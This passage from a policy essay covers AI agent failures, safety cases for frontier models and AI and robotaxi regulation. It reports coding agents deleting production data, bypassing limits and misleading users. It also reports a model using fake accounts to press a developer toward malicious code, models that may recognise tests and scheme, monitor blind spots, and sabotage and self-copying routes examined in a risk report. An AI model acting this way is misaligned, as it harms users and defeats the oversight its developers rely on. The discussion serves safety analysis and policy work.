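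*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* classified 134 of its incidents, or 24.5%, as destructive operations. In 18.3%, the agent bypassed limits on its authority, and in 15.7% it misled the user. These percentages are shares of the paper's incidents, so they don't measure how often agents fail.

Developers' own tests suggest that newer models are much more careful. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates on a test of destructive actions in production systems. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25% of the time, Opus 4.6 (the model in the PocketOS case) 8.2%, and Mythos Preview 0.8%.

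OpenAI tested whether models would go beyond their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a big improvement, but a model that passes all of 300 trials could still fail one time in 100. OpenAI also reported in its safety overview that Astra was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions at work, such as ones that could lose data.

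In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its newer model Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. When Anthropic monitored the later Mythos 5.1, it flagged unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. It judged that these actions were attempts to complete the user's task. If an agent produces 50 outputs during one task, a rate of 0.01% could affect up to one task in 200.

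Results from outside the big developers are less reassuring. *VeriHarm-Bench* (November 2026) tests whether coding agents cause unintended harm while doing harmless tasks. The agents completed 95.1% of the tasks but only 37% without causing harm, so in about 58% of cases they completed the task but also caused harm. The benchmark is designed to find this kind of failure, so the rate in everyday work is probably much lower. Still, a company that checked only whether its agents had finished their tasks would have missed all of this harm.

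*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested agents on about 7,400 coding problems and also found widespread violations of their limits. Giving the agents purpose-built tools reduced misbehaviour by up to 52% without making them worse at their tasks. The paper concludes that solving the problem requires changing the actions available to an agent. The PocketOS case supports this conclusion, since the agent had clear written rules but also a token that let it break them.

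Agents are probably getting safer per task, but the number of accidents also depends on how much work companies give them. If the failure rate fell tenfold but agents did ten times as many risky tasks, the number of accidents would stay the same.

### What six cyber agencies recommend

The guidance on agents came out on 1 May 2026, as CISA (2026), one of two American agencies behind it, announced. The others are from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It divides the risks into five categories:

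| Risk | What can go wrong | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs | An attacker uses a purchasing agent's access to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure | A system checks permissions only at start-up, so an attacker can exploit an outdated approval |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way | An agent turns off security updates because they require restarts |
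| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | One agent invents a result and others treat it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an action | Several agents handle a payment, and scattered records hide which one made the mistake |

A small Australian case illustrates the behaviour risk. A user's AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The assistant couldn't undo the removal. Like pedestrians who share the street with robotaxis, the other customer had never agreed to deal with an AI system.

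The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data or systems. Organisations should expand an agent's access and independence gradually and reduce them if it fails. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

They also say that current tests can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. Until tests and standards improve, they say, organisations should plan for agents to behave unexpectedly, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

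This is sensible advice, but it has no legal force, and it would rule out many of the jobs that companies most want agents to do. The guidance also lists dozens of measures without saying clearly which should come first, and a small company like PocketOS can't do all of them. It should probably start by restricting permissions and keeping separate backups, because these limit the damage no matter why the agent goes wrong.

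### Four safeguards in one example

Suppose 200 clinics with 2,500 patients each share a database, and they want an agent to remove duplicate records. The agent mistakes 1% of patients for duplicates, mostly fathers and sons who share a name and address. If it can delete records everywhere at once, 5,000 patients lose their records.

The clinics could limit the damage in four ways:

- **Least privilege** means giving the agent only the permissions its task needs. Its token lets it read names and addresses and mark records as duplicates, but not delete them, and expires when the job ends.
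- **Reversible actions** give people time to correct mistakes. Marking a record hides it for 30 days, during which staff can restore it.
- **Separate backups** protect the data if the first two safeguards fail. Every night, the clinics copy the database to another provider, using a login that the agent can't reach.
- **Staged rollout** limits how many patients one mistake can affect. The agent works on a copy of the data, then at one clinic, then at ten, and only then at the rest.

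The copy might reveal the mistake straight away. If it doesn't, the agent hides 25 patients' records at the first clinic. One of those patients phones for an appointment, a receptionist can't find the record, and staff restore all 25. Engineers then correct the matching rule before the agent reaches another clinic.

Being able to undo an action helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. Crane noticed within minutes because a whole database had vanished, but 25 missing records are much easier to overlook. Railway's 48-hour window is also rather short. If an agent deletes something on a Friday afternoon, the window closes on Sunday afternoon, before many offices reopen.

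Some actions can't be reversed. If an agent emails a patient's test results to the wrong person, restoring a backup won't undo the disclosure. A person should approve actions like these in advance, but approvers soon stop checking carefully if they have to approve everything, just as drivers stop watching a car that usually drives well. The clinics should make as many actions as possible reversible and require human approval only for the few that aren't.

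## General-purpose AI models: can safety be shown before release?

Many software agents run on general-purpose AI models, such as Claude or GPT, which companies rent out for almost any task that involves text or code. Requiring safety first makes sense only if somebody can show that such a model is safe. Developers can argue fairly well that their models aren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but that argument weakens as models improve, and nobody has a convincing replacement.

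### Why the usual methods strain

Aircraft engineers specify what each part must do, then check that it does it. Developers of language models can't work this way. They train a network on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and find out afterwards what it can do. They can write down how they want the model to behave, but they can't point to the part of the network that carries out a given requirement.

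The model also has no fixed use, so testers can try only a tiny share of what people will ask it to do. If a developer runs a million varied tests without a serious failure, and the tests resemble real use, then by the rule that applied to taxi trips it can be 95% confident that the serious failure rate is below three in a million. If people use the model a billion times a day, that still allows for up to 3,000 serious failures a day.

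Lee and colleagues point out that evaluators often have no agreed right answer to check a model against, so they compare it with the people or software already doing the job. But a finding of "no worse than before" means little if nobody measured how safe the old system was. They also warn that a business renting a model may not control its updates. A hospital that tested its booking assistant thoroughly in March could be running a different model in April.

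A language model may behave differently in a safety test than in use, because it can pick up clues that it is being tested. During an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test. Either would produce the same good scores, but only better training would make the models safer in use.

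### What a safety case for a model has to prove

Most safety cases for AI models rest on one or more of the claims below. Joshua Clymer and colleagues described them in *Safety Cases* (2024), an early guide for AI developers.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't cause serious harm | It fails at the necessary tasks even when skilled testers switch off its safeguards and give it good tools | Testers miss an ability, the model underperforms on purpose, or better tools appear after release |
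| Safeguards would prevent the harm | Expert attackers can't get past the filters and monitors, and staff respond to alarms in time | Someone finds a new attack, or the safeguards don't cover every route |
| The model is inclined to behave safely | It behaves well in many realistic situations, and studies of its internal workings find no sign of hidden aims | The model recognises tests, or misbehaves only in situations that nobody tried |

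Inability is the easiest of these to test. If an attack on a power grid requires five steps and the model can't do the third even with expert help, it can't carry out the attack alone. But this argument no longer holds once a model learns the missing step. Developers also run out of tests that are hard enough. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on Anthropic's latest risk assessment, notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research no longer distinguish between its models because the models do so well on them.

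Safeguards can have gaps that their operators don't know about. The same post reports that for eleven months Anthropic overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. After finding it, the company raised its estimate of the risk that its models had helped people make known chemical or biological weapons.

The hardest thing to prove about a model is that it is inclined to behave well. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported in 2025 that a new training method cut the rate at which models schemed in tests from over 10% to under 1%. But the researchers couldn't rule out that the models behaved better partly because they more often recognised they were being tested.

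### The safety engineers' objection

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but follow little of the method. They object mainly that these cases start too late, after the model is finished. The developer tests the model, finds no serious danger and concludes that it is safe to release, without having to justify earlier decisions, such as which data to train on and whether to use an architecture whose reasoning is harder to read.

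They also found errors in the arguments. In one published template, the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests on evidence with no reasoning to connect the two. A test score can't support that claim until someone explains why the tests cover the attacks that matter.

Definitions of harm are another weak point. Clymer and colleagues count a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with badly specified goals becomes a hazard only when it crosses that line. A safety engineer would list the bad goals as a hazard from the start and then work through a fixed order of remedies. For help with biological weapons, that might go as follows:

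1. Try to remove the hazard, here by taking dangerous material out of the training data. The data are too vast for this to work completely.
2. Reduce what remains, by training the model to refuse and adding filters.
3. Write down the risk that is left, and name someone who is responsible for accepting it or spending more to reduce it.

British safety law requires companies to reduce risks until reducing them further would cost grossly more than it was worth. This test is hard to apply to a small chance of human extinction, because the harm is so large that almost no precaution looks too expensive. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for rigorous assessment of each case, but that doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

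The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a different criticism of safety cases. He thinks they encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence, throughout development. Developers should do this, but the evidence can't make up for not understanding the model. An aircraft engineer knows why a thicker spar makes a wing stronger, whereas a developer who changes the training data usually has to test the finished model to learn whether the change helped.

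### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed attempts at such a case. Its longest argument concerns misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic considered whether a model working inside an organisation could misuse its access in a way that later led to catastrophe, and examined eight routes, including sabotaging safety research, hiding flaws in code and copying itself to outside computers. The assessment covered Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic was using only internally.

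The company concluded that the risk was low. In October 2025 its staff had rated the risk from earlier models "very low" (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). The new conclusion depended mainly on these claims:

- The models probably can't hide serious misconduct from Anthropic's tests and monitoring.
- The misbehaviour that Anthropic has seen is unlikely to lead to a catastrophe.
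- Severe misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely to run through all of a model's behaviour.
- If a model did try to cause harm, Anthropic would probably catch it in time, because it would need several attempts.

Most of the argument depends on the claim that a model can hide misalignment from tests. If there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and tests would detect this nine times in ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5%. But if the model can hide so well that tests would catch it only two times in ten, an identical clean result lowers the chance only to about 4%.

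The argument from repeated attempts has a similar weakness. If monitoring has an independent 20% chance of catching each attempt, it will catch at least one of 20 attempts almost 99% of the time. But if the monitor can't recognise that kind of attempt, it will miss all 20, which is a common-cause failure in the safeguard itself.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.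 After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So the reviewers accepted the conclusion largely because they judged the models incapable of catastrophic harm, an argument that will stop holding as models become more capable. It may already be getting weaker. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

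In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) also accepted a conclusion but not the evidence offered for it. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research with catastrophic results, but found that Anthropic's staff survey was too small and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR relied instead on other evidence, including its own tests.

Anthropic's search for past incidents shows that monitoring can miss them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. The fourth dated from January but came to light only in August, because the first search had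 missed some of the relevant transcripts. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. That is reassuring, but it used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, so a blind spot in Claude could have affected the result.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a real check. METR has disclosed that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR's criticism of Anthropic suggests that these ties haven't silenced it, but METR has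 no power to stop a release.

Better access would help, but the science is also immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment scores, but training may have just taught the models to do well on the benchmarks that produce those scores.

### Safe by construction

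The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also wants developers to bear the burden of proof, thinks they should build systems whose safety follows from their design. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed machines that are uncertain about what people want. A machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. An uncertain machine can treat a person's decision to switch it off as evidence that it was doing the wrong thing.

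*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Russell wrote with David Dalrymple and others, describes a more formal approach. Engineers would write a mathematical model of the AI's surroundings and specify precisely which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then prove that the AI stays within those limits, or at least give an upper bound on the chance that it won't.

This could work quite well for narrow jobs. An AI system controlling a power network might propose any switching command, while a small verified program blocked those that would overload a line. Engineers would need to verify only the small program, not the AI model. But the proof would be only as reliable as its model of the network, and it wouldn't cover harms nobody had specified, such as the AI persuading an operator to disable the program.

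Nobody knows how to write the list of acceptable effects for a general-purpose model. A rule like "don't manipulate the user" can't be expressed as a number the way a power line's maximum load can. Feakins and colleagues also doubt that formal methods can handle large neural networks, since engineers have long questioned whether these methods are practical even for modest software. AI tools now make long proofs much easier to write, but people still have to decide what to prove.

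Leading developers therefore mostly rely on testing before release and monitoring afterwards. The argument for this approach is that it works on existing models and that monitoring can reveal failures nobody predicted. It is reasonable for harms that developers can spot early and reverse, but much weaker for a model that could do irreversible damage before anyone reacts, or one that behaves well until it has an opportunity to cause harm.

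### Access, export controls and licensing in the United States

President Trump's June 2026 order told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for developers to voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Just Security argues that the administration could lawfully have required participation only under an existing statute, which the order doesn't rely on, or a new law from Congress.

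But the government soon found another way to stop a model. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which had to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the government apparently acted because Amazon had reported a way around the model's safeguards, and it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed two weeks later that, under government pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to vetted organisations.

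In October the legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, agrees that the framework is voluntary "in name only" and says the administration declined to publish it. Licensing is a fair description of the government's power, since a company that has seen a rival's model disappear will hesitate to refuse a request. But applicants for a license should know what they have to prove, and a developer can't prepare evidence for a secret standard. The framework also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), even though nobody can recall them once they are released.

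The James Madison Institute opposes a compulsory checkpoint and warns that any such power will become a political tool. It prefers the voluntary testing that Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed since 2024. The June action supports its warning, because the administration was already in conflict with Anthropic and outsiders couldn't tell whether safety was the real motive. A published standard and a right of appeal would reduce that danger but not remove it.

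In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law for frontier developers. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

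A law placing evaluators inside companies would answer part of Gyges's criticism, because Anthropic could no longer withdraw their access at will. But the waiting period looks short, since METR's lightweight review appeared 67 days after Anthropic published its risk report, and by then the company had released a newer model.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Anthropic does have an interest in rules that it can afford to follow and its competitors can't. But this plan would let the government stop Anthropic's own training, and it targets frontier developers, so it would not apply to most small companies.

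The charge better fits an earlier draft bill, which Anthropic had circulated in Congress before Politico published it in October. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the draft would override significant parts of state law and seemed to make it extremely hard for the government to block a model. Officials would have had to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. METR couldn't confidently rule such risks in or out even with Anthropic's cooperation, so a government would rarely have been able to meet that test in time.

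## Who must prove safety: three bodies of law

The United States, Britain and the European Union all make companies responsible for the safety of what they sell, but differ over what a company must prove, who checks and when. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and a robotaxi can start service without federal approval. Britain has passed a law requiring the government to authorise a self-driving vehicle first. The EU's AI Act also covers AI in power, water and traffic control. It lets most providers assess themselves, and the EU has postponed the relevant duties until December 2027.

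### The United States: carmakers certify themselves

The federal standards that American carmakers certify their vehicles against don't cover how well an automated system drives.

In July 2026, NHTSA let Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, charge for rides in a vehicle with no steering wheel or brake pedal. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* sets a limit of 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Zoox had to apply because some standards assume a human driver. A company that removes the driver but keeps the manual controls would not need this permission. NHTSA could ask whether the vehicle stops as quickly as one with a brake pedal, but not whether the software drives well. According to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), the agency wrote that it had "no authority to require a higher level of safety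 performance" when deciding on an exemption.

NHTSA wants to fill this gap. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, plans to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them, before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) reports that companies would still certify themselves against the new standards. The standards would be a real improvement, because anyone with a test track can check a claim about a published test, while nobody can check a general claim that a car is "safe".

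Until then, the only approval before launch comes from states such as California.

### What the SELF DRIVE Act would change

Representative Bob Latta introduced the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (H.R. 7390) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 5 February 2026. It would ban the sale of any driving system at Level 3 or above unless the manufacturer has developed a safety case. The case would have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk" of accidents, death or injury.

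The manufacturer would have to describe the sensors and backups, the operational design domain, its hazard analyses and its criteria for deciding that the results were good enough. It would also have to explain how the vehicle meets a list of competencies, including recognising the limits of its domain, responding to pedestrians and emergency vehicles, obeying local traffic law and reaching a minimal risk condition when necessary.

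But the manufacturer would choose the pass mark and decide whether it had passed. NHTSA would see the safety case only if it asked, and wouldn't have to approve it. Even Boeing, whose own staff approved the safety analyses of MCAS, needed a certificate from the FAA before it could deliver the 737 MAX.

NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to turn the requirement into a formal safety standard. If it missed the deadline, it would only have to tell Congress why. Sidley points out that federal vehicle standards must by law be objective, but the competencies use words like "appropriately" and "necessary". If a robotaxi took 40 seconds to move out of an ambulance's way, the company and NHTSA could easily disagree about whether it had responded appropriately.

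Two parts of the bill are clearly useful. One would require vehicles to let passengers order a safe stop and then get out. The other would require manufacturers to report their automated mileage every quarter for five years, which would let NHTSA compare their crash rates.

However, the planned database covers only crashes, so most of the stoppages during the San Francisco blackout would not have appeared in it. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan asked for better data on stoppages and their effects on first responders. Another bill would set national standards to keep automated vehicles from impeding emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

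### One national rule, or fifty

The SELF DRIVE Act would also limit state law. States could not ban the sale or introduction of a system once its manufacturer had developed a safety case, and they could not demand separate reports of crashes in the federal database.

Companies want this because state rules vary so much. Some states require permits, some allow only testing and others require a person behind the wheel. Hillary Cain of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, told a House hearing in January that national standards would help America lead the world in automated vehicles. She also expects the vehicles to reduce crashes and help elderly and disabled people get around.

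Safety is also a good argument for a national rule. If Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, a state that bans them is probably causing injuries. Few states can afford the engineers needed to assess a driving system, and it makes little sense for all fifty to repeat the same work.

Michael Brooks (2026), who runs the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, argued at the same hearing that the draft bill offered no such national standard. He compared the safety case to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". His other main objections were:

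- The bill would override state rules even though no federal standard for automated driving existed.
- It covered only Level 3 and above, so it left out Level 2 systems such as Tesla's, which have been involved in many more deaths.
- It required less reporting than NHTSA already did.
- It didn't stop companies from using contracts to force injured customers into private arbitration.

Brooks also feared that states would lose control of traffic law, insurance and vehicle registration. The version Latta introduced in February expressly protects state control of all three, and under it a safety case doesn't exempt a company from common-law liability. It doesn't resolve the objections in the list.

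Sidley thinks the wording may let states regulate vehicles already in use, for example by revoking a dangerous fleet's operating licence. If so, California could still suspend a company, as it suspended Cruise. But it could no longer keep a new system off the road while it examined the evidence.

The bill would therefore strengthen federal law but weaken oversight in the states that now check most carefully. Congress could fix much of this by making companies file their safety cases and leaving state permits in place until NHTSA had reviewed those cases.

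### Where the American bills stand

A House subcommittee sent the SELF DRIVE Act to the full Energy and Commerce Committee on 10 February by 12 votes to 11, according to FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). Debbie Dingell, who had written the draft with Latta, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against the bill, although she expected the two parties to agree on a law eventually. Opponents objected to the limits on states and to weak reporting requirements.

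In June the committee still hadn't reached a bipartisan agreement (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). The bill's deadline for setting up the crash database, 30 September 2026, has passed.

Driverless trucks have more support. The House transportation committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill that includes rules for them, by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May. Under the bill:

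- The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a standard. Each manufacturer's safety case would have to show that its truck is at least as safe as a human-driven one.
- A person would have to be on board when the vehicle carried mainly children, or hazardous materials that require warning placards.
- Remote drivers would need to be in the United States and qualified to drive trucks. Time spent monitoring a truck would count towards their legal limit on driving hours.
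- An advisory committee would consider how many trucks one remote worker can safely be responsible for.

A limit on trucks per worker would address the staffing problem that the San Francisco blackout exposed, but a limit suited to ordinary days might be too high in a disaster.

In the Reason Foundation's *Driverless Cars* (2026), Marc Scribner, a policy analyst there, defends the use of safety cases. He says experts don't yet agree on a suitable performance standard or how to test it. That is a good reason not to fix a single test too early. But it also makes it hard to decide whether a manufacturer's safety case is good enough, so somebody other than the manufacturer needs to read it.

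The truck rules had not become law by mid-November. Campaigners wanted the committee to abandon the whole bill, mainly because of how it divides money between roads and public transport (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the committee next year, said he wouldn't start from scratch. Congress has extended the existing transport law until 11 December (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*). Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January will lapse, and members would have to reintroduce it.

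### Britain: permission first

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. Under its main scheme, a vehicle can't legally drive itself until the transport secretary has authorised it. The vehicle must be able to travel without a person monitoring it, to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law.

Ministers must publish safety principles that define what is safe enough and aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. British criminal law already uses a similar test, since a motorist who falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver can be guilty of careless driving.

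This standard is higher than the average driver's performance, but harder to measure. Police records show how often drivers crash, but don't separate careful drivers from careless ones. Regulators will have to estimate the benchmark, perhaps by excluding crashes that involved alcohol, drugs or speeding, and companies will dispute the estimate.

The Act makes two kinds of company responsible. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the developer or manufacturer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody inside has to be ready to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems. One company can do both jobs. In a blackout like San Francisco's, the self-driving entity would be responsible for an error in how the cars handled dark signals, and the operator would be responsible for an overwhelmed team of remote assistants.

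If something goes wrong, the government can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend its authorisation. Hiding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, so a British company that behaved as Cruise did could face prosecution under the same law that governs its authorisation.

Separate inspectors will investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame or liability. Aviation has worked this way for decades. Staff are more likely to admit mistakes to an investigator who isn't building a case against them, and other companies can learn from the findings, which they couldn't do after the Wuhan stoppage.

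### Britain's timetable and the London pilots

Most of the Act depends on detailed rules that the government must write separately. The government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it brought forward the start of small commercial pilots without a safety driver to spring 2026.

Waymo then chose London for its first European service, and Uber planned a pilot there with the British developer Wayve. Both aimed to carry passengers in 2026. A taxi-like pilot needs a permit from the government and the consent of the local taxi regulator, which in London is Transport for London. The government must also consult traffic authorities and the emergency services. San Francisco's fire department would have welcomed a similar right to be consulted before Waymo expanded there.

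The pilots start before the main authorisation scheme, so their first passengers won't have its full protection. This is a reasonable way to begin if the fleets stay small. But unless the permits limit each expansion, the pilots could grow into a large service before the government finishes the rules.

Britain's caution also has a downside. Waymo's public driverless service started seven years before the British system is due to be complete. If Waymo's cars would have been as safe in Britain as in America, some people have suffered avoidable injuries in the meantime. The number is probably modest, since robotaxis would have done only a small share of British driving, and British roads have less than half as many deaths per mile as American ones.

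### The European Union: high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sorts AI systems by their use. Its list of high-risk uses includes "safety components" in road traffic management, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

Robotaxis mostly fall under Europe's separate system of vehicle approval, so the AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply to them directly.

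The Act doesn't make entirely clear which infrastructure systems count as high-risk. Its introductory notes describe safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but that the service can run without, such as water-pressure monitors. On that reading, an AI system that closes a valve when the pressure gets too high is high-risk, but one that decides how much water to pump might not be, even if an error could cut off a city's water. The Act's formal definition is broader and includes components whose failure endangers people, so companies and regulators could disagree about the pump controller.

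Suppose a company sells the valve system to water utilities. It has three main jobs before the first sale:

1. **Risk management.** The company identifies the foreseeable dangers, including misuse. It removes what it can through better design, adds safeguards against the rest, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It tests the system against measures chosen in advance and keeps the analysis up to date after the sale.
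2. **Human oversight.** The company designs the system so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it safely. The Act specifically mentions people's tendency to trust a machine too much. The utility must give the job to staff with the right training and authority.
3. **Conformity assessment.** The company checks its own quality controls and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules.

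For infrastructure, the third step does not require an outside assessor. Independent bodies check some biometric systems, as well as AI in products such as medical devices that already need outside approval. Legislators limited the role of outside assessors, at least at first, partly because few assessors had experience with other kinds of AI. As a result, the company selling the valve system both decides which risks are acceptable and certifies that decision.

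The oversight rules are also easier to satisfy on paper than in practice. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists and that the operator attended a course, but will find it much harder to tell whether the operator would notice a wrong decision after two years without one. Planted errors, like those proposed for testing approvers at banks, could reveal this, but the Act doesn't require them.

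After a system is sold, national authorities can demand its documents, order the company to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Companies must report a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure within two days. A ten-hour power cut that harmed nobody might not qualify, because the power came back. Regulators could therefore miss the minor failures that would help them anticipate a major one.

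### Why Europe postponed its rules

The duties for infrastructure were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards explaining how to comply weren't ready. Some countries also hadn't appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules.

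The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and other listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Commission had a point, since a company can't easily prove its testing is adequate when nobody has defined adequate testing. Still, 127 civil society groups opposed the wider package as a historic rollback of digital rights. Much of their concern was about privacy, but the delay also weakens safety.

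The AI Act generally exempts systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. A private utility that installs an AI controller in November 2027 could run it largely unchanged for 15 years without it ever having to meet the high-risk rules. The 16-month delay gives companies more time to sell exempt systems, and infrastructure operators tend to keep equipment for a long time.

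The EU could have delayed only the duties that depend on unfinished standards. Keeping records and giving people a way to stop the system don't require years of further technical work, and both would be useful after an accident.

### The three systems compared

None of these laws would clearly have stopped the accident at PocketOS. The American and British laws cover vehicles, and the AI Act doesn't treat a coding agent as high-risk just because it can delete a company's database. Shared failures also get little attention, although Britain's detailed rules for operators could still address them.

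| Question | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the law cover? | Vehicles | Self-driving vehicles | Listed uses of AI, including infrastructure safety components |
| Who must prove safety? | The manufacturer | The developer or manufacturer; operators also need a licence | The provider of the AI system |
| To what standard? | Federal rules for vehicle parts, with none for automated driving; "no unreasonable risk" under the SELF DRIVE Act | At least as safe as a careful and competent driver | Remaining risk that the provider judges acceptable |
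| Who checks before use? | No federal body, though some states require permits | The government | Usually the provider itself |
| What happens after a failure? | Recalls, fines and lawsuits | Fines, suspension, prosecution and no-blame investigation | Fines and orders to correct or withdraw the system |
| When does it apply? | Self-certification applies now; the SELF DRIVE Act is only a bill | Pilots from 2026, full system due in late 2027 | December 2027 for infrastructure |
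| What does it leave unchecked? | Driving ability before launch, and stoppages without a crash | Driver assistance that a person must supervise, and possibly failures across a whole fleet | The provider's own judgement before sale, and most older systems |

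## What the failures share, and how they could become catastrophic

A faulty sensor, a power cut and a mismatched login are ordinary events, but each led to a serious failure because the protection against it was missing or stopped working at the same moment.

| Case | Failure mode | Trigger | Who bore the harm | How soon people noticed | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | A flue overheats and tears open | Low water, often at a stop | Passengers and crew | At once, but finding the causes took years | Better pumps, pressure tests and licensed engineers made explosions much rarer |
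| Elixir Sulfanilamide | The solvent destroys patients' kidneys | A new recipe that nobody tested for toxicity | Patients, including 34 children who died | About five weeks | A nationwide search for the bottles |
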